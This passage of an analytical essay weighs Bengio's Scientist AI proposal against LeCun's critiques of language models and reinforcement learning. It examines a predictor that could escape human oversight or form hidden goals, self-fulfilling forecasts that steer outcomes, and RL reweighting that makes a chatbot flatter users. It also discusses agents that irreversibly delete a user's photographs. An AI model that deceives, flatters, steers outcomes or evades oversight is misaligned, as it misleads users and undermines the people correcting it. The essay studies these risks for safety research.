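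Now add measurements showing that gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator. A spinning globe that bulges in the middle predicts this difference, so give the measurements a probability of 0.9 under $R$. A rigid disc accelerating upward would produce the same reading everywhere, so $F$ has to blame faulty instruments all over the world. Give that a probability of one in a million. Treating the two pieces of evidence as independent under each hypothesis, the odds become

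$$\frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = 1 \times \frac{0.99}{0.9} \times \frac{0.000001}{0.9} \approx 0.0000012.$$

Ten thousand more posts by the society's members would hardly change this. Once the group exists, its members will repeat its claims whether or not they are true, so each new post is about equally likely under both hypotheses. The Predictor should therefore assign a probability close to 1 both to the claim that the FAQ describes the Earth as flat and to the claim that the Earth isn't flat, and these answers don't contradict each other.

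Bengio hopes that the same treatment will deal with goals learned through imitation. If an author wrote "I will do anything to avoid being switched off", the training data attributes the sentence to the author. The Predictor has to explain the sentence, perhaps by the author's fear of death or the plot of a novel. Its training gives it no incentive to produce such sentences as its own.

The interviewer pointed out that today's models mostly reject conspiracy theories too. Bengio agreed and said he was thinking more of the biases that most people share, which current models do reproduce. These are a harder test than flat-Earth claims, which only a minority believes and a lot of physics contradicts. If nearly everybody repeats an error and no measurement bears on it, the only evidence against it is its poor fit with the Predictor's other beliefs.

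The pipeline also still depends on human judgement. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although astronomers inferred it from many measurements rather than measuring it directly. Few would object, but somebody has to decide which other well-supported conclusions count as verified.

### Learning causes from records

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, raises a more basic difficulty. It argues that learning what causes what requires either actions, which RL lets an AI take, or prior assumptions about causes. For example, if people who take a certain vitamin live longer, the vitamin may prolong life, or healthy people may be more inclined to take it, and more records of the same kind can't show which is true.

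A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find: for example, that causes generally come before effects, and that people are usually right when they use causal language. The response was that a system relying on these assumptions would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

Bengio's better reply is that the records needn't come only from passive observation. He told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI could learn from what any agent did and what happened next. If doctors assign the vitamin at random and publish the results, their trial is just as informative to a system that took no part in it. The 2026 paper also requires the Predictor to answer questions about interventions, such as what would happen if everyone in a town were given the vitamin, which is different from what one should infer on learning that they already take it.

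This answers the claim that the Predictor itself must act, but someone still has to intervene in the world. The paper assumes that, as records accumulate, they reveal everything observation could reveal about the world's causal structure, but real archives have gaps. If nobody has run a trial of the vitamin, the Predictor should remain uncertain about its effect. It could estimate how much a trial would reduce that uncertainty, and people or an agent built around the Predictor could then run the trial. An AI that runs its own experiments might well learn faster than the Predictor, and Bengio's reply doesn't remove that disadvantage.

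### Training that ignores consequences

Rewriting the data is meant to prevent goals learned from imitation. To prevent goals learned from reward, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed outputs never influence how the model is adjusted. Neither the loss nor the update rule may favour a Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its answers. The rule also covers which saved version to release, so engineers couldn't pick the one whose forecasts had turned out best in use. They could still add those outcomes to the records for a later training run. The Predictor may also forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as nobody trains it to prefer some effects to others.

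Accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because some forecasts make themselves true. In the paper's example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast sets the odds. If the Predictor announces a 60% chance of a step to the right, the chance becomes 60%, and the same goes for any figure between 25% and 75%. If the Predictor announced 75% whenever the marker was to the left of position 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right, the marker would drift towards 10 and stay near it, even though every forecast was accurate.

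The formal definition rules this out by symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and share the same past, swapping them must not change how the Predictor answers. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so a Predictor that outputs 75% for a step right at position 3 must output 75% for a step left at position −3. Steering towards 10 would break this rule because it requires a push to the right at both positions.

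The paper states that the protection has limits. The rule allows steering towards zero because it is perfectly symmetrical. How much the rule forbids in the real world depends on how many such symmetries there are, which the paper doesn't analyse. A partly trained network will also make asymmetrical errors, so the researchers require the symmetry only of the training process, not of every Predictor it produces along the way.

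### The safety bound

The exact posterior may be harmless, but training never quite reaches it and could pass through dangerous Predictors on the way. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers. The definition assumes a guardrail that withholds any answer the Predictor itself rates as too risky. The increase in risk is calculated from $P_n$, so it covers only harm that could be expected from the available evidence.

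Next, sort all possible Predictors into bands with roughly equal loss. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks, before training. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

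The proof is short. Within any band, the dangerous share starts at no more than $R_{\text{shell}}$ and grows by at most the factor $C_{\text{bad}}$, so it ends at no more than $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The average over the bands can't exceed that limit either. If one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training can multiply that share by at most a million, the final probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

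The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, the paper's example is a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

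The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, but the number means little unless they are. A single flaw, such as a general tendency to underrate psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors, and such a flaw might not be rare. The appendix includes a version of this caveat, noting that harmful errors can be far less rare if they line up with directions in which the network can vary widely with little change in the loss.

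In his 2025 talk, Bengio used the game of Go to make the argument about rarity. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$. Yet RL has produced programs that beat the best human players, because it rewards winning. The rarity of dangerous networks among random ones therefore offers little protection if a training signal favours them, so the bound depends heavily on $C_{\text{bad}}$. Consequence-invariant training removes any direct signal towards harm, but a dangerous Predictor might still resemble a good one in some way that training favours. The paper argues, but does not prove, that such accidental correlations should be weak.

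Nobody can compute either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the guarded system would be safe if its predictions matched the posterior exactly. This assumption could fail, because many answers that are acceptable individually could add up to something harmful.

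The theorem leaves out a good deal:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- people who use an honest Predictor to do harm;
- adversarial queries, and data or a prior that someone has rigged;
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors interacting.

In the May interview, Bengio called a harmful outcome "astronomically unlikely" under his conditions. The theorem supports this only if $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ is astronomically small, and the arguments that it is are so far informal.

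### Could the Predictor still acquire goals?

Training doesn't reward the Predictor for influencing the world in order to predict it better, which critics of oracles have argued a sufficiently capable predictor will start to do. Its loss depends on a fixed set of records and the posterior they imply, and manipulating people afterward can't make those records easier to explain. The Predictor also has no memory between queries, which would make a long campaign of manipulation harder to sustain.

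But a network can develop a goal-directed process that nobody rewarded. To predict people, the Predictor has to represent their plans and deceptions in its weights, and some of those representations might shape its own answers. The paper argues that such a process could do serious harm only by underestimating risks across many queries. These errors would raise the loss, because the designers must give questions about harm a minimum weight in training. When the Predictor reasons through the Explainer, it also works with statements in ordinary language that people can read and estimates the probability of each one.

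The researchers admit that this isn't a full solution. A network may contain information that never appears in its stated explanations, and extracting it is an unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Their reply is strong against the idea that prediction creates an incentive to seek power, but weaker against the possibility of a goal arising by accident, because it then depends entirely on how rare such accidents are.

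### Prediction without imitation

Bengio and colleagues show how to recover next-token probabilities from the Predictor, so it should be able to do everything a text predictor does. Given the opening of a document, they form the statement "the next token is *flat*", which is true if the real continuation starts with that token. The Predictor's probability for this statement is the one a language model would assign to the token, and repeating this for every token gives the whole distribution. They offer this as a construction in principle, and nobody has yet shown that a trained Predictor would match a language model of the same size.

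Ordinary pretraining is already close to consequence-invariant, so the ban on learning from consequences mostly separates the Predictor from RL-trained agents. The Predictor differs from a base model in that it has to estimate whether the claims in the text are true, and people can ask for this estimate directly.

Bengio therefore objects to using a prediction of what a person would write as an answer to a question about the world, or as a decision about what to do. He does not object to prediction itself, including predicting text. His Predictor should predict what the Flat Earth Society will publish next as well as any language model does, but it should not use that prediction to answer a question about the Earth.

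## Whether LeCun's objections survive reinforcement learning

In 2023, when LeCun posted his compounding-error formula, a typical chatbot read a question and immediately wrote its answer. The agents of 2026 have trained on their own attempts, and they write out their reasoning before acting, run their code and read the error messages. Some of LeCun's four arguments describe the older systems much better than the newer ones. The compounding-error argument is the easiest to test because its assumptions are simple.

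### Errors a model can recover from

The formula, $(1-e)^n$, gives every token the same chance $e$ of going wrong, independently of the others and with no way back. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* accepts the algebra but proposes comparing it with a model that allows recovery. At any moment the text is either on track or off track. With each new token, an on-track text goes off track with probability $e$, and an off-track text gets back with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ tokens, then

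$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t).$$

This settles at the point where as much probability leaves the track as returns to it, so that $e\,p = r\,(1-p)$ and

$$p = \frac{r}{e+r}.$$

If $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$, an error lasts 20 tokens on average, and the text is on track about 98% of the time (0.05/0.051), however long it gets. Even if an error lasts 100 tokens on average, the text is still on track 91% of the time. With the same error rate, LeCun's formula gave a 10,000-token answer a 0.005% chance of being good.

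But these figures measure different things. The chance that a 10,000-token text contains no errors is still 0.005%, which is the relevant figure if a single wrong token spoils the result, as in a long password. In a chain of thought, only the conclusion has to be right, and a model can correct a wrong step later. Sawtell-Rickson gave the open model Llama 3 the false opening that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple. The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead, although in some other attempts it kept the wrong company.

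An agent can't undo every mistake. If it deletes the only copy of a user's photographs, nothing it generates later will restore them. Suppose an agent makes an error about once every thousand tokens, and one error in a thousand is irreversible. It then makes an irreversible error about once every million tokens, so it has a 99% chance of avoiding one in a 10,000-token job but only about a 37% chance in a million-token episode. LeCun's exponential decay still applies, but only to irreversible errors, so the strength of his objection depends on how common those are.

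### Errors that lead to more errors

The assumption of independence can also fail in the other direction, with one error making the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one of the words, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so $e$ was not constant.

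To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Much larger models coped well with a long history if it was correct but still did worse after one full of mistakes, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models. One might expect errors to lead to more errors in a system trained to continue text, since a transcript with many wrong sums probably has more to come.

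Unlike ordinary models, Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. RL may have made them less likely to continue the pattern of errors and more likely to get the sum right. But they also had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, which may explain the result, since removing the history helped ordinary models too. The experiment shows that an autoregressive model can avoid this spiral of errors, but not that RL is the cause.

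### A failure at the first step

A language model can also fail because it never learned to predict the right token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the star-shaped puzzle described earlier to separate this problem from compounding error. They trained transformers and Mamba models on 200,000 puzzles, numbering the points at random and shuffling the connections so that memorising the answers wouldn't help. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they chose the correct arm no more often than chance.

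Teacher forcing gives the model the first step, and Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the shortcut this allows, which is to follow the arm from there. Models learn the shortcut quickly, and then only the first step is left to learn. The right answer to that step gives them very little help in discovering the general method, which is to work backwards from the goal. To check this, the researchers placed the models at the start of a random arm, and the models almost always followed it to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

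In a five-arm puzzle, a model goes wrong 80% of the time at the first step and hardly ever after that. If errors were compounding, the model would instead have a small chance of a mistake at every step, and its score would fall as the arms got longer.

Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the models had to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, even those trained from scratch learned the task, because each step back has only one possible direction. The researchers also hid the true path from the models during training so they couldn't use the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but usually the models couldn't fit even the training data.

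The reversed models still produced one token at a time, so autoregressive generation wasn't why the others failed. A reasoning model could write the reversed path in its working and then copy it out forwards. RL with an automatic checker would reward such working whenever the model happened to produce it, whereas ordinary training on bare answers never shows the model any working.

### Practice on its own outputs

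Researchers who train machines by imitation met compounding error long before LeCun posted his formula. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a learner that copies an expert and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert gets into. Over a task of $T$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most $\varepsilon T$. A mistake may take the learner into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it could get every remaining step wrong, up to $T$ of them. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore be as large as

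$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2.$$

A task ten times as long could have a hundred times as many wrong steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite this work as an earlier version of the worry about language models.

The standard remedy is to let the learner act and then train it on the situations it reaches. If it learns to recover from a mistake within $u$ steps on average, the expected number of wrong steps is about $\varepsilon T u$. For an error rate of 0.001, a task of 1,000 steps and a recovery time of 20 steps, the original bound allows all 1,000 steps to be wrong. With recovery, the expected number is about 20, or 2% of the task, as in the two-state example.

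RL trains the model on its own attempts, mistakes included, and gives it more reward when it recovers from them. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers had already proposed RL as a fix for exposure bias in 2015. Learning this way can be slow, because a single reward at the end of a long episode doesn't show which step went wrong.

The benefit doesn't depend on rewarding success, however. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own outputs without anyone marking those outputs right or wrong. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, has the model write several eight-token continuations of a real text. A frozen copy of the original model converts each continuation, and the real one, into a long list of numbers that describes its content. A continuation scores well if its numbers resemble those of the real continuation and differ from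 those of the other attempts. The second condition discourages the model from writing the same safe phrase every time. The score is the reward in an RL update, and computing it doesn't require knowing whether a program runs or a translation is correct.

*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on coding and translation, this method was about as accurate as RL with a checker and more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. It also predicted unseen text better than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains directly for that, while RL with a checker made the model worse at predicting text than it had been before. Although the models practised on only eight tokens at a time, the match to real text also improved over longer passages. The method also worked on raw code from the web, for which no tests exist. On programming languages other than Python, it improved the model,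 while ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much of this would carry over to a frontier agent working for days.

LeCun was right that a system trained only on other people's text has little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. But he concluded that models should stop generating text autoregressively, and models trained with RL or energy-based fine-tuning still generate it that way.

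### Tasks that take a person a week

If errors compounded as LeCun expected, models should have remained unable to complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is the time the task takes a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

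In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), extended the series. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

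Few of METR's tasks are very long, so its time horizon estimates for individual models are rough. Cotra gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The trend is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

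Equal multiples of human time don't add equal difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' early progress up the chart may have looked more impressive than it was, but that isn't true of the recent progress from hours to days.

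None of this refutes the formula. If unrecoverable errors came at a constant rate, a model with even odds on 40-hour tasks would complete about 80% of 13-hour tasks and 25% of 80-hour ones. Its horizon would still double if its error rate halved. Sinha and colleagues make this point using LeCun's assumptions. When accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the task length a model can complete at even odds rises from 69 steps to 693, though the improvement would look negligible on a test of short tasks. The measurements do count against LeCun's conclusion that the problem was "not fixable" without a major redesign, because developers have made agents reliable over far longer tasks while keeping the autoregressive language model at the centre.

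### Work that is hard to check

In 2024, LeCun listed mathematics among the things LLMs are not good for, but it is now among their strongest subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. It scored 164 for software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

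Epoch has also tested AI models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. In October, the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

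METR's November update contains a similar contrast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results bear on LeCun's explanation for the success of LLMs in code and mathematics, which is that reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. Designing an evaluation and scoring a philosophical argument are also done entirely in text and code and require no knowledge of how physical objects look, but there is no automatic way to check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify answers and so supply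 the reward for RL. Checkability fits the evidence better than LeCun's explanation, but it may not be the whole reason, because developers have also put special effort into those two fields.

A model that does poorly at research planning may have had too little useful practice at it. A lack of sensory experience would be a strange explanation. The gap may close as developers find better ways to judge such work. Fable's score in November was 17 points above the best score in October, which suggests that the gap could close quickly if the two rounds are comparable.

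### A world model inside a policy

LeCun's main complaint about agents is that they can't predict what their actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have the information needed to predict this. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct a world model from those choices, regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

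Suppose, for example, that a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70% of its attempts, and an observer wants to infer that rate from the goals the robot chooses. The observer offers it two goals for ten attempts, succeeding at most $k$ times or succeeding more than $k$ times, and the robot indicates its choice with its first action. When $k$ is six, a competent robot aims for more than six successes, which has a 65% chance. When $k$ is seven, it aims for at most seven, which has a 62% chance. The observer can infer from this switch that the success rate is about 70%.

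In the theorem, $P$ is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to some next state, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate reconstructed from the agent's choices. The agent must handle all goals made up of as many as $n$ successive sub-goals. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best that any agent could achieve. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

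If $n$ is 101, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $P$ is 0.7, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. The error shrinks as the agent can achieve longer goals. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed some goals completely.

The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states and rules that don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Language-model agents break these last two conditions, because they see only what their tools return and choose tokens partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to cover both. For agents that act at random, the extension requires $\delta$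 to be less than one half.

Richens and colleagues also proved that there is no such guarantee for myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about how the world works.

The theorem blurs LeCun's distinction between agents that react and agents that have a world model. A policy that maps situations straight to actions can contain a world model, and must if it is general enough. But models that fall short on Epoch's research tasks aren't general in the required sense, so the theorem doesn't show how accurately they can predict consequences. It also doesn't show that an agent uses those predictions when it acts. A model might correctly answer, if asked, that deleting a folder would destroy the only copy of some photographs, and still issue the command.

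The theorem is least informative about rare and irreversible events, which include the accidents that worry LeCun most. With the same $n$ and $\delta$ as before, the bound allows an error of nearly five in a thousand for an outcome whose probability is one in a thousand. An agent could be highly competent by the theorem's standard and still act as if the outcome never happened. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, which excludes environments with irreversible events, since nothing leads back to the state in which the photographs exist.

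Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build explicit world models, and they cite LeCun's 2022 design as one example. Some developers of language-model agents hold a similar view. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to predict the next state of an agent's environment. Such a model can serve as a separate simulator, or one model can learn both to predict and to act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that research on these agents has concentrated almost entirely on the policy, and calls world modelling "a crucial missing piece". This agrees closely with LeCun's own view, but he also says that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting consequences, and these models are being trained to predict them in text.

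### Robots

LeCun's case is strongest for robots. A software agent can copy a project, try an edit and throw the copy away if the tests fail. A robot learning to clear a table has to practise either on real dishes, which it can break permanently, or in a simulator that may get the physics wrong. A clean kitchen also has no test suite, so somebody has to build a reliable way to judge the robot's work before RL can begin. The conditions that keep the compounding-error argument from applying to software agents are therefore much harder to arrange for robots.

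Partly for these reasons, robotics researchers have taken an interest in world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the approach particularly relevant to machines that must understand and act in the physical world. But it applies the term to many designs, including video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict a robot's observations and actions together. LeCun has argued against training models to predict every detail of a video, so he would reject some of these designs. Richens and colleagues also point to agents, some of them robots, that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. Robotics gives good support to LeCun's view that machines need to predict the effects of their actions, but less to his view of how they should learn to predict them.

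### What is left of the four arguments

The argument about search holds for a model that has to answer at once. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, very large models that gave only the answer could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn. GPT-5, using a chain of thought learned through RL, managed 2,176. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. So a fixed amount of computation per token is no barrier once the model can write as many tokens as it needs. LeCun can still argue that this is an inefficient way to search. The Epoch models relied on their first attempts, which suggests that agents don't search very thoroughly when nothing checks their work.

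LeCun's version of the compounding-error argument applies to models trained only to predict text. It applies to agents trained with reinforcement learning only where mistakes are irreversible. His argument that text carries too little information is now much weaker for mathematics and software, but it is still strong for the physical world.

LeCun's claim that language models can't predict consequences at all is wrong. The weaker claim, that agents don't reliably check the consequences of an action before taking it, still holds. Reinforcement learning gives them a reason to check only if the training environment penalises the damage they cause. For example, an agent rewarded for freeing disk space won't learn to avoid deleting photographs unless some of its training runs include photographs and penalise their loss.

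## Whether reinforcement learning makes a different kind of system

LeCun's arguments fit models trained only to predict text better than they fit agents, while much of Bengio's case applies only to systems trained on reward, so the two appear to be criticising different things. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL) starts as a base model, and RL may only make some of that model's outputs more likely and others less likely. If so, the agent is a predictor with shifted probabilities, and the two critiques may share a target. The answer depends largely on what counts as a difference, since RL could change the system's form, its abilities, or what training selects its outputs for.

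### The best policy under a penalty

Let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving the answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that answer. If training simply maximised the average reward, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time and never anything else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers often prevent it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model makes each answer, and average over the new model's own answers. With a weight $b$ on the penalty, training maximises

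$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} = -b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}.$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad J(p) = b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term of $J$ does not depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $p^*$.

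Suppose a user asks what a chatbot thinks of a business plan. The base model gives a flattering answer with probability 0.1 and an honest one with probability 0.9, and raters give flattery a reward of 1 and honesty a reward of 0. Training multiplies the odds of flattery, initially 1 to 9, by $e^{1/b}$.

| Penalty weight $b$ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
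| 0.25 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

Bayes' rule also multiplies prior odds by a factor for the evidence, as in the flat-Earth calculation. Korbak and colleagues therefore read $p_0$ as the prior, $e^{r/b}$ as the evidence and $p^*$ as the posterior. But the evidence here is the assumption that the answer came from a policy that scores well with the raters, not information about business plans, and the plan is no better at $b = 0.1$ than at $b = 1$. Bengio's Predictor is also meant to produce a Bayesian posterior, but it updates on records of the world, so the shared mathematics is no reason to expect the chatbot to be honest.

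Filtering the base model's answers gives the same distribution without any training. The base model answers many times, and the filter keeps every flattering answer and each honest one with probability $e^{-1/b}$. At $b = 0.25$, the filter discards about 98% of the honest answers, and 86% of the remaining answers are flattery. Korbak and colleagues treat such filtering and RL as two ways of approximating the same target. They doubt that RL is the right framework for fine-tuning language models, because reward without the penalty ruins the model and a related method that isn't equivalent to RL works about as well.

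This is a good argument for continuity of form, but it puts almost no limit on what RL can do. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, and any policy $p$ that does the same is optimal under the reward $b\log(p/p_0)$. If the example had a third answer with a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 2, that answer would appear 0.02% of the time at $b = 0.1$ and 83% of the time at $b = 0.05$, so reweighting alone can make a one-in-a-billion answer the usual one.

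Current training often only loosely limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at the same distance from the base model. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used a penalty weight of 0.0001 and occasionally replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. If every round reached its optimum, the round after each replacement would multiply the odds of flattery by $e^{1/b}$ again. At $b = 1$, flattery would rise from 23% after one round to 45%, 69% and then 86% over the next three, matching the level after a single round at $b = 0.25$.

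### Scores for whole answers

LeCun has long worked on energy-based models, which give a whole answer one score instead of giving each token a probability. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score, so $p^*$ is an energy-based model with the score $r/b + \log p_0$. Such models are easy to write down but very hard to sample from. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares how many terms each kind of model must add up to make its probabilities sum to 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, an autoregressive model adds up 100,000 terms at each step, or 10 million in all, while an energy-based model would have to add up $10^{500}$.

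Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that the two kinds of model nevertheless correspond one to one. Let $s$ be the text so far and $r(s,y)$ the part of the whole score that comes from adding the token $y$. An autoregressive model reproduces the energy-based one exactly if it scores each token by

$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s y), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{y'} e^{q(s,y')},$$

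where $sy$ is the text with $y$ added, and the $V$ term drops out when $y$ ends the answer. This is a special case of the soft Bellman equation from RL. An ordinary Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best that can follow. The soft version counts everything that can follow, with the high-scoring continuations counting most.

Suppose that in the star-shaped puzzle with five arms, the path to the goal has a score of 5, the other four paths have a score of 0, and anything else has probability 0. After the first step there is only one way to continue, so the first step toward the goal gets the full score of 5. The right arm then has a probability of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or 97%. The ideal next-token predictor chooses well at the hub because the first token's score already depends on whether that arm ends at the goal.

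Bachmann and Nagarajan's models still failed at that step. Blondel and colleagues attribute this to training that never reaches the minimum of the loss. Their proof treats the model as a table with a free entry for every context, whereas a real network has to learn to estimate $V$, a sum over all possible futures, from the text so far. Converting an energy-based model directly would take time exponential in the length of the answer. The paper's bound on the error from imperfect learning is loose. If every token score is within 0.01 of its ideal value, the bound still allows a KL divergence of 20 for a 1,000-token answer, so the two models' probabilities could typically differ by a factor of nearly half a billion.

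An older experiment, in Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), measured the gap between what a model can express and what it learns. The researchers generated strings of 30 random binary digits and kept only those containing a particular pattern. They trained an autoregressive network on the strings, built an energy-based model on top of it, and then used a method related to RL to train a second autoregressive network to match the energy-based model. With 500 training strings, the second network produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the first. With 20,000, the difference disappeared. The researchers had given the energy-based model a feature that detected the pattern, which was a large hint. Still, the two networks had the same form, so the first could have represented the pattern but didn't learn it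 from ordinary training on a small sample.

Autoregressive models can look ahead in principle, but LeCun can still object that they often fail to learn to do so. RL is one way to teach them.

### Predicting an action and taking it

So far, the next state has been just the old text plus a token. The argument that reinforcement learning makes a different kind of system starts with agents that act in a world they don't fully know. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. When the model predicts the expert's actions, seeing the expert open box 1 is excellent evidence that the prize was there. When the model has to choose for itself, it gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks, say, box 1. If it then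 treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, but half the time it gets the frog.

Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the box. The two updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta).$$

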